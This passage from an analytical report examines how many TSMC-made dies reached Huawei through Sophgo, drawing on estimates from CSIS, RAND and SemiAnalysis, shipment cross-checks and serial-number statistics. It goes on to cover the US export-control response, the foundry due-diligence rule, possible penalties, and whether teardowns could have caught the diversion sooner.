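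TSMC's yield was almost certainly better. CSIS reports that when Nvidia moved its graphics processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, about 41.5 per cent of the dies had no defects. The processor was probably the 826 mm² A100. At the same defect density, about 49 per cent of 910B dies would have no defects, or 39 per wafer. TSMC had several more years to improve the process before the Huawei dies were discovered, so the true figure may be considerably higher, but TSMC has not published it.

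The price Huawei paid provides a rough check. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo and that TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies. If 2.9 million is the gross number, Huawei would have bought about 36,000 wafers at $13,800 each. If all 2.9 million work and the yield was 60 per cent, it would have bought about 60,000 wafers at $8,300 each. Someone who knew the price per wafer could estimate the yield. At $10,000, for example, Huawei would have received 50,000 wafers with 4 million gross dies, and 2.9 million working dies would mean a yield of 72.5 per cent. This works only if SemiAnalysis obtained the money figure and the die count separately, because if it calculated one from the other, the check would only reproduce SemiAnalysis's assumptions.

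### Disabled cores

If a defect ruins one of a processor's cores, the chip designer can switch that core off and sell the die as a slower model. According to CSIS, Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips for this purpose and blows them after manufacture. Huawei probably does something similar. The die in Kurnal's photograph has 25 cores, and Epoch AI lists versions of the 910B rated from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Different numbers of active cores or different clock speeds could explain that range.

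A disabled core suggests that some dies had defects, but it does not show how many. Suppose a design has 25 cores, each with a 4 per cent chance of a fatal defect, and the rest of the die is ignored. Only 36 per cent of dies would have 25 good cores, but 74 per cent would have at least 24. Huawei could roughly double its usable output by advertising a 24-core product and, for consistency, switching off one good core on every perfect die. If the chance of a defect were only 1 per cent, 78 per cent of dies would be perfect and 97 per cent would have at least 24 good cores. A teardown of the product would find 24 active cores in either case.

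Companies also disable parts that work. Nvidia made the A800 for China by blowing fuses on its A100 chips, which slowed the connections between chips to keep them within US export limits. Dies that fail completely never reach a dealer, so a laboratory never sees them. The yield is in the foundry's and designer's test records, which also cover the rejected dies.

### Where the estimates came from

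Three widely repeated figures for the number of TSMC dies that reached Huawei appeared within six weeks of each other in 2025:

| Source and date | Number of dies | Evidence disclosed | Independent of the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 7 March | More than 2 million | Unnamed government officials | Possibly, although Lennart Heim commented on a draft |
| Lennart Heim of RAND, 8 and 29 April | Nearly, or about, 3 million | None | Unknown |
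| Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 16 April | 2.9 million | A reference to the firm's own model | Unknown |

CSIS's figure has the clearest origin. The date comes from later testimony by its author, Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DeepSeek*. The report says government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and Huawei now had all of them. It adds "If true" before working out the consequences. Officials with access to TSMC's disclosures would be well placed to know, but the report does not say which government they worked for or what records they had seen. Their figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with an estimate of 3 million.

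Tom's Hardware later reported that Huawei had obtained "as many as two million" dies, presenting what had been a minimum as a maximum.

Heim's estimate appeared next, in Freifeld's Reuters story of 8 April about the US investigation of TSMC. Heim said TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Three weeks later, in a commentary for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025), he put the number at approximately 3 million dies. Neither text explains how he arrived at the figure.

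According to the commentary, the dies also amount to about a million Nvidia H100 processors. This figure follows from the estimate of 3 million dies and is not a separate estimate. A 910B is usually rated at 320 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 989 trillion, so 3 million dies are equivalent to 3 million × 320 ÷ 989, or about 970,000 H100s.

SemiAnalysis published the most detailed breakdown. Its figure of 2.9 million dies would be enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. The firm cites its data-centre model as the source of a production chart, but does not explain in the free part of the article how the model produced the number. In September, it raised the figure to "more than 2.9M" and again gave no method.

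The agreement between Heim and SemiAnalysis would be strong evidence if they had worked separately from different records. Their figures differ by about 3 per cent, which is very close for a secret transaction, and many people would round 2.9 million to "nearly three million". A shared source would explain this, as would one of them relying on the other. Heim spoke to Reuters eight days before the SemiAnalysis article appeared, so he didn't take the number from that article. But SemiAnalysis also sells data privately, so the publication dates don't show who had the figure first. They may also have reached it independently, but an outsider can't tell from what they have published.

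CSIS attributes its figure to officials, but it also thanks Heim for feedback on earlier drafts of its report. He therefore probably knew about that figure before he gave Reuters his own, and he evidently had some reason to go higher.

CSIS and SemiAnalysis may also have counted different things. Foundry customers often buy whole wafers, including the dies that don't work. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei bought wafers, but it treats all 2.9 million dies as usable when it calculates how many processors they could make. If the 2.9 million included faulty dies and 70 per cent worked, Huawei would have had 2.03 million good dies, and CSIS and SemiAnalysis could both be right. There is no evidence that this explains the difference, but neither organisation defined its count precisely enough to rule it out.

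The dates are equally imprecise. Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made the chips "in recent years", but RAND places the failure in September 2024. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers in 2024 and repeats the $500 million figure. SemiAnalysis describes the dies as supplying chips across 2024 and 2025.

The number is probably between two and three million, according to officials and analysts who have not published their evidence. TSMC and the US investigators could replace this estimate with an actual count of wafers.

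### Does the die bank add up?

SemiAnalysis also publishes estimates of Huawei's processor shipments, which allow a partial check. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated shipments of 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 2025 figure was partly a forecast. For 2024, Epoch AI records that SemiAnalysis attributed about 50,000 units to the 910C.

| Year | 910B units | 910C units | Dies in finished units |
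|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 457,000 | 50,000 | 557,000 |
| 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Total | 609,000 | 703,000 | 2,015,000 |

If all those dies came from TSMC, a stock of 2.9 million would have had about 885,000 left at the end of 2025. Some dies are also lost in packaging, when they are joined to each other and to the memory. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, and Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent. If those rates applied to both models, Huawei would have used between 2.5 and 2.7 million dies, leaving 200,000 to 400,000.

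SemiAnalysis expected the die bank to run out within nine months of its September article. If Huawei spread its 2025 shipments evenly over the year and used only TSMC dies, the stock would have lasted another 11 months with no packaging losses, or about five months at CSIS's loss rate. Nine months is within that range, so the firm's figures are consistent to this extent.

In the same article, Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That would take nearly 2.5 million dies, more than enough for all 805,000 processors that Huawei was due to ship that year. Huawei would then hardly have needed the die bank in 2025, yet the article says that Huawei depended on the bank through 2024 and 2025. Perhaps the forecast for SMIC included TSMC dies by mistake, or counted dies that SMIC would finish too late to use, but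 readers can't tell without the underlying model.

Shipment figures also don't show which estimate of the die bank is right. A bank of 2 million dies would nearly cover the total in the table if none were lost. With losses included, it would fall 500,000 to 700,000 dies short, and SMIC could have supplied those. Other shipment estimates are lower and would require fewer dies. Epoch AI reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated shipments of 450,000 910Bs in 2024 and 350,000 of each model in 2025, which together contain 1.5 million dies. The Financial Times put 2024 shipments of the 910B at 200,000.

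Memory supply also affects the calculation. Patel and colleagues say that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs with eight stacks each. They believed that memory, rather than dies, would limit Huawei's production. In that case, much of the die bank could sit unused, and the number of processors sold would be a poor guide to how many dies Huawei had received.

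A random sample of 910Cs from late 2026 should include some SMIC dies if the estimates below are right. Epoch AI estimates that leftover and smuggled memory could support another 430,000 910Cs in 2026. These would need 860,000 dies, or about 1.08 million with packaging losses of 20 per cent. Roughly 2.5 million dies had already been used at the same rate of loss, so the total would be about 3.6 million. A TSMC stock of 2.9 million would fall about 700,000 short, and SMIC would have to make up the difference. If a laboratory opened 20 910Cs from different batches and found only TSMC dies, either the stock was larger than SemiAnalysis thought, or Huawei had built fewer chips, or TSMC dies were still arriving.

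### Apple's A9

Apple's A9 processor shows how analysts can estimate a split between foundries if they have enough units. Apple introduced the chip in September 2015 in the iPhone 6s and 6s Plus. Chipworks, a Canadian laboratory that merged with TechInsights the following year, opened several phones and found two different dies. One, marked APL0898, came from Samsung's 14 nm process and measured 96 mm². The other, marked APL1022, came from TSMC's 16 nm process and measured 104.5 mm².

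Finding one phone with each foundry's chip was enough to prove that Apple used both foundries, but the teardowns could not show how many phones had each chip. If a random sample of ten phones contained six TSMC dies, for example, TSMC's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent.

Owners provided a much larger sample without opening their phones. The iPhone's software contains a code for the circuit board model, and Apple used different codes for the two chips. The code was N71AP on an ordinary 6s with a Samsung chip and N71mAP on one with a TSMC chip. A developer released an app that read the code, and the results from many users gave a running estimate of the split. If one foundry's true share were 60 per cent, an estimate from 2,500 randomly chosen phones would normally be within 2 percentage points of it.

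The app's users were not a random sample. People who install an app to find out who made their processor are probably keener and earlier buyers than most, and Apple could have changed the mix of foundries from month to month or between the two models. The results also gave only a share, and converting it into a number of chips required sales figures. Apple published total iPhone sales at the time but did not break them down by model.

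The method needs teardowns as well as the app, because nobody can say which foundry a code stands for until a laboratory has opened at least one phone with that code. To use the method on the Ascend 910C, researchers would need a code or some measurable behaviour that differs between TSMC and SMIC dies, a confirmed example of each, and results from many working cards. No SMIC example has been confirmed yet, and the companies that own thousands of cards have little reason to let outsiders test them.

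### Estimating from serial numbers

If a manufacturer numbers its products in order, analysts can estimate the total from a few serial numbers. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks and their parts. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published the results in 1947. For June 1940, the statistical estimate was 169 tanks, while conventional intelligence had suggested about 1,000. German records found after the war showed that the actual figure was 122.

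In the simplest version, the numbers run from 1 to an unknown total, and every item is equally likely to be in the sample. If k items have a highest number of m, the standard estimate is

**Total = m + m ÷ k − 1**

The highest observed serial number cannot exceed the true total, so the formula adds the average gap between the observed numbers. If a laboratory has five Ascend cards and the highest serial number is 400,000, the estimate is 400,000 + 80,000 − 1, or just under 480,000 cards. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence follows the same reasoning as the sampling limit and is 400,000 ÷ 0.05^(1/5), or about 728,000. Five serial numbers would therefore provide far more information about the total than five foundry attributions.

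Huawei might not number its Ascend cards in a single unbroken sequence from a known starting point, as the method requires. Many manufacturers put the factory, date or product version into the serial number, or start a new sequence for each batch. An analyst can sometimes work out such a format from a large set of examples, as the Allies did, but five would rarely be enough. Huawei could also defeat the method by numbering its cards at random.

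Card serial numbers cover all cards, including those with SMIC dies, so an analyst estimating TSMC's production would need numbers assigned to the dies themselves. Foundries and designers often record a die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer in fuses on the die, where test equipment can read them. The lot numbers would probably not help directly, because a foundry may use one numbering sequence for all its customers. A gap of 10,000 between two lot numbers could then consist mostly of lots made for other companies.

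Counting how many sampled dies came from the same wafer would be more informative, because the more matches there are, the smaller the order probably was. The calculation resembles the birthday problem. For an even chance of finding two dies from the same wafer, an analyst would need about 263 randomly chosen dies if the order was 50,000 wafers, and about 84 if it was 5,000. As with foundry shares, cards from the same batch would distort the result, since their dies are more likely to have come from the same wafers.

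Laboratories that have opened Ascend chips may already have some of these numbers in their photographs and test data, but they have good reason not to publish them. Huawei could look up a card's serial number in its sales records and identify the customer who passed the card on.

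## What regulators can build on a teardown

The US government began acting on the 910B finding months before anyone published an estimate of how many dies Huawei had received. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the Commerce Department stopped some of TSMC's shipments to China, restricted Sophgo, required foundries to make new checks on their orders, and warned companies about using Ascend chips. These measures required different levels of proof, and the teardown supplied only part of the evidence.

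### The official response

In November 2024, Reuters reported that the department had sent TSMC an "is-informed" letter imposing a licence requirement. From 11 November, TSMC had to stop shipping certain AI and graphics processors, at 7 nm or more advanced, to customers in China. The letter came only a month after TechInsights' report because the department could send it without first writing a general rule. It applied to all customers in China, so the department did not have to prove which of them had supplied Huawei.

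On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced the foundry rule and the listing of Sophgo and 15 other companies. The bureau accused the companies of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance Chinese chip production. To list a company, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. TSMC's match between the die and Sophgo's order could meet that standard without proof that Sophgo had delivered anything to Huawei. A mistaken listing can be hard to undo, because the committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

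The guidance of 13 May 2025 affected many more companies. BIS told firms everywhere that the development or production of Huawei's Ascend chips had probably violated US export rules. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explains that the warning relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, use or service an item subject to US rules while knowing that someone has broken those rules in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so by announcing the probability, BIS gave the whole industry the required knowledge. It had used the same method in 2022, when it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of US controls.

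The BIS guidance on Ascend chips applies whether SMIC or TSMC made the die. BIS reasoned that the chips probably came from plants using controlled US technology, and that a company on the Entity List may have produced, bought or ordered them. A manufacturing date would help a company show that its Ascend chip is lawful more than the foundry's name would, because TSMC could still deliver some dies to Huawei until September 2020.

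BIS officials have told industry groups that the prohibition covers supplying a part for a server that contains an Ascend chip, or updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum, a former US export-control official, finds the legal basis for this unclear, because the supplier is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself.

### How the foundry rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses a weakness exposed by the Sophgo case: foundries relied on what customers told them about a chip's performance. Design files are hard to judge, and some contracts forbid foundries from analysing them. An earlier warning sign applied only to products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS had concluded that smaller chips could also exceed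 the performance limit. A foundry might also sell a harmless-looking die that another firm then combined with others into a restricted product.

The new rule starts from the process node, which the foundry always knows:

1. If a logic die uses a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors such as FinFETs, the rule presumes that it is a restricted data-centre chip.
2. An "approved" or "authorised" designer can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limit.
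3. For other designers, the presumption falls if the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
4. Only two kinds of company may attest to the count: the foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China; or a packaging firm that BIS has approved. The customer's word is not enough.
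5. If none of this overcomes the presumption, the foundry must treat the die as restricted and obtain any licence its destination requires.

The original lists named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, and 24 approved packaging firms, including TSMC. Authorised designers were companies based in Taiwan or certain other countries, with no Chinese parent, that agreed to supply information for the foundry to pass on to BIS. Since April 2026, they have also had to apply for approval, and their authorised status lapses 180 days after they apply. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have qualified for either category.

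The rule appears to contain a drafting error. One paragraph requires a foundry to presume that packages "below" 30 billion transistors are restricted, but BIS's explanation says "exceeding", and only the explanation fits the rest of the rule.

### Comparing a die with the threshold

The rule lets a foundry estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. WikiChip gives TSMC's N7 a density of 91.2 million. For the die that Kurnal photographed and labelled 910B, the calculation is:

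**665.61 mm² × 91.2 million per mm² = 60.7 billion transistors**

This is about twice the 30 billion limit. If Huawei used only the faster N7 cells, which take up about 40 per cent more area, the figure falls to roughly 43 billion. That would still exceed the new limit, but not the 50 billion in the old warning sign.

An N7 die reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at 329 mm² by this method. A 350 mm² die is estimated at 31.9 billion, but its true count might be well below the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that the method can give a figure "significantly higher than the true transistor count", and in close cases it lets the foundry estimate the number from the design file instead. An outside laboratory does not have that file. Its estimate can give reasonable confidence that a small die is below the limit, but if the estimate is slightly above the limit, the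 laboratory would have to strip and image the die's layers to get a better count.

The threshold applies to the combined transistor count of all the advanced logic dies in a package. Two 300 mm² N7 dies would each have an estimated 27.4 billion transistors, but a package containing both would have 54.7 billion. A laboratory therefore has to find every logic die before it can check the attestation.

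A transistor count above 30 billion leaves the presumption in place, but whether the chip's export is restricted depends on its performance. BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input. The chip is restricted if the result is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and the result divided by the logic die area in mm² is at least 5.92. A 910B rated at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 5,120, so it is restricted. The slowest listed version, at 280 trillion, scores 4,480, but dividing that by 665.61 mm² gives 6.7, so it is restricted too. The die area from a teardown can therefore determine whether a chip is restricted, although the speed has to come from a datasheet or a working chip.

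| Statement under the rule | Who makes it | What a teardown can check |
|---|---|---|
| The die uses a process covered by the rule | Foundry | The fins and pitches usually settle it |
| The package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | Foundry or approved packaging firm | An estimate from the area and density of each logic die |
| The package has no high-bandwidth memory | Foundry or approved packaging firm | Whether the sample has any |
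| Performance is below the limit | Approved or authorised designer | Die area and number of cores, but not speed |
| An eligible company packaged the chip in an eligible place | Foundry or approved packaging firm | Little, because marks can be false |
| The designer has no Chinese parent | Designer | Nothing |

Even a clear mismatch might not prove that an attestation was false. If a laboratory finds high-bandwidth memory in a package that should have none, someone may have added it by repackaging the die after the approved firm shipped it.

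### Changes in November 2026

For more than a year, it was unclear whether BIS would enforce the foundry rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system issued just before the foundry rule. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote a letter urging BIS to clarify that the foundry rule was still in effect. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, which quotes the letter, describes the 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule either, but the letter says only that the announcement had created ambiguity.

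*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whether the change affects a designer that is neither approved nor authorised depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade press article, reports that BIS sharply narrowed the route through approved packaging firms to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

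The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets a US licence. Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes. For the designers affected, a low transistor count may no longer be enough to avoid needing a licence. This makes the process node more important, and a cross-section can identify the node much more reliably than it can establish the transistor count.

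### What the die cannot prove

To show that TSMC broke the 2020 Huawei rule, the government would have to prove several things that no microscope can show:

- **US jurisdiction.** The rule covers chips made with equipment derived from specified US technology, but a finished die doesn't show which firm's tools made it. Investigators can use the foundry's equipment records. BIS also maintains that nobody can produce advanced chips without US technology, software and tools.
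- **No licence.** BIS can check its own files. An outsider usually can't.
- **Knowledge.** Investigators need order forms, emails and records of what TSMC asked Sophgo about the end user.
- **Date.** The die narrows the range, but production and shipping records are needed to show which version of the rules applied.

BIS may not have to prove that TSMC knew Huawei was involved. Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to send chips above a performance limit to anyone in China. If TSMC shipped such dies to Sophgo in China without a licence, it could have broken that rule even if Sophgo had kept them all. BIS changed the limits in October 2023, so investigators would need to know the date of each shipment as well as the chip's performance.

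A legal presumption makes some of this easier. Normally, whoever alleges a violation has to prove each part of it. With a presumption, they prove a simpler fact, and the law then assumes a conclusion unless the other side disproves it. Under the foundry rule, the simpler fact is that a foundry is exporting an advanced logic die. BIS doesn't have to prove how fast the chip runs, because the foundry must produce an acceptable statement that the chip is not restricted.

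This presumption covers only the type of chip, not whether the foundry knew who would receive it, and it applies only to foundries and packaging firms. It also came too late for the Sophgo case, since foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025, more than three months after TSMC said it had stopped making and shipping the die.

The May 2025 guidance also shifts the burden. Lichtenbaum writes that a company may be liable if it deals in a Chinese chip above the performance limit and cannot show that BIS authorised the chip's production. The company would have to get that evidence from its supplier, and a teardown could not provide it.

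Political statements sometimes go further than the evidence. Moolenaar's letter calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and says that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies through it. BIS said publicly that it listed the companies because they were advancing Chinese chip production on Beijing's behalf and posed a risk of diversion to Huawei. Neither reason is a finding that Sophgo supplied Huawei, and the estimates in the millions come from analysts and unnamed officials.

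### The possible penalty for TSMC

*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, cites sources who said the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. A $1 billion fine would therefore require at least $500 million in sales. Eight days later, SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million. That may be independent support, or one figure may have come from the other.

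The legal maximum is a poor forecast of what a company will pay. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reports a penalty equal to half the value of Bosch's sales to Huawei. The same proportion of $500 million would be $250 million, close to the $252.5 million settlement between BIS and the equipment maker Applied Materials that Arnold & Porter (2026) describes, although that case was about equipment connected with SMIC.

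*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) noted in April 2025 that it was unclear how or when the case would end. No charge, settlement or fine for TSMC appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

### Acting on an unpublished report

The TechInsights report was the starting point for official action, but when the government took these steps, it also had information that wasn't public. TSMC had compared the die with its own records and reported a possible diversion, and SemiAnalysis later wrote that the government had obtained Ascend chips itself.

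Speed is a good reason for regulators to act before a teardown is published. If TSMC had made 2.9 million dies at an even rate from January 2024 until it stopped on 11 October, it would have made about 71,000 a week, and waiting a month for a second laboratory could have let roughly 300,000 more leave the fab. Publication might also expose the seller of the card.

A company cannot challenge measurements it has not seen. The laboratory might have used a poor reference sample or opened a repaired card, and it benefits commercially from a striking result. An error can also harm companies that had no part in the original sale, especially when the government warns a whole industry.

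An unpublished report seems a good enough reason to ask a foundry to search its files and briefly pause a matching order. The foundry can usually confirm or reject the match within days, so a mistaken pause can be short. A large fine should require more checking. The government could give the accused company the images, measurements and sample history in confidence, and have another laboratory examine a second sample. This would let the company check the conclusion while protecting the supplier.

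### Could routine sampling have caught it sooner?

The 910B was in servers as early as 2022, and iFlytek unveiled a 910B system in August 2023, 14 months before the TechInsights report. Nobody has shown publicly that those early systems contained dies from Sophgo's order. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers in 2024, while Tom's Hardware says TSMC produced them in 2023 and 2024. TSMC could therefore have made the first of these dies less than ten months, or nearly two years, before one was discovered.

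The laboratory work can be quick. TechInsights named the Kirin 9000S's foundry after a 24-hour analysis. But someone has to buy a card first, and Epoch AI estimates that a die takes about 16 weeks to become a finished chip after it leaves the fab. If buying and examining a card took another eight weeks, a laboratory could report 24 weeks after the first dies left the fab. The table assumes that TSMC made 2.9 million dies at a constant rate and would have stopped as soon as it heard the result.

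| | Production began January 2024 | Production began January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until TSMC stopped in October 2024 | 41 weeks | 93 weeks |
| Dies made before the laboratory reported | 1.7 million | 0.75 million |
| Dies that an earlier halt could have prevented | 1.2 million | 2.15 million |

These figures are close to a best case, because they assume that the laboratory happened to buy one of the first cards with a TSMC die. If Huawei had stored the dies for six months before packaging them, the result would have come in week 50. That would have been too late to prevent any production under the 2024 assumption, though it could still have prevented the production of about 1.3 million dies under the 2023 assumption. If Huawei was also using SMIC dies, a small sample might have included none from TSMC.

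A check at the foundry can stop the first shipments, whereas sampling has to wait until the dies are in a product that someone can buy. If the January 2025 rule had applied to Sophgo's order, the large die would have remained presumptively restricted, and TSMC would have needed a licence before shipping it to China. Governments can also require tests before export. A January 2026 rule makes independent testing in the United States a condition for some chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). These tests can measure performance directly, but only on the chips that the exporter submits.

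Routine sampling would be most useful for finding orders that got past these checks. Regulators could buy cards from different batches and send scaled images of the dies to every foundry able to make them. TSMC's search apparently took only days, so most of the avoidable delay was in getting a card to a laboratory.
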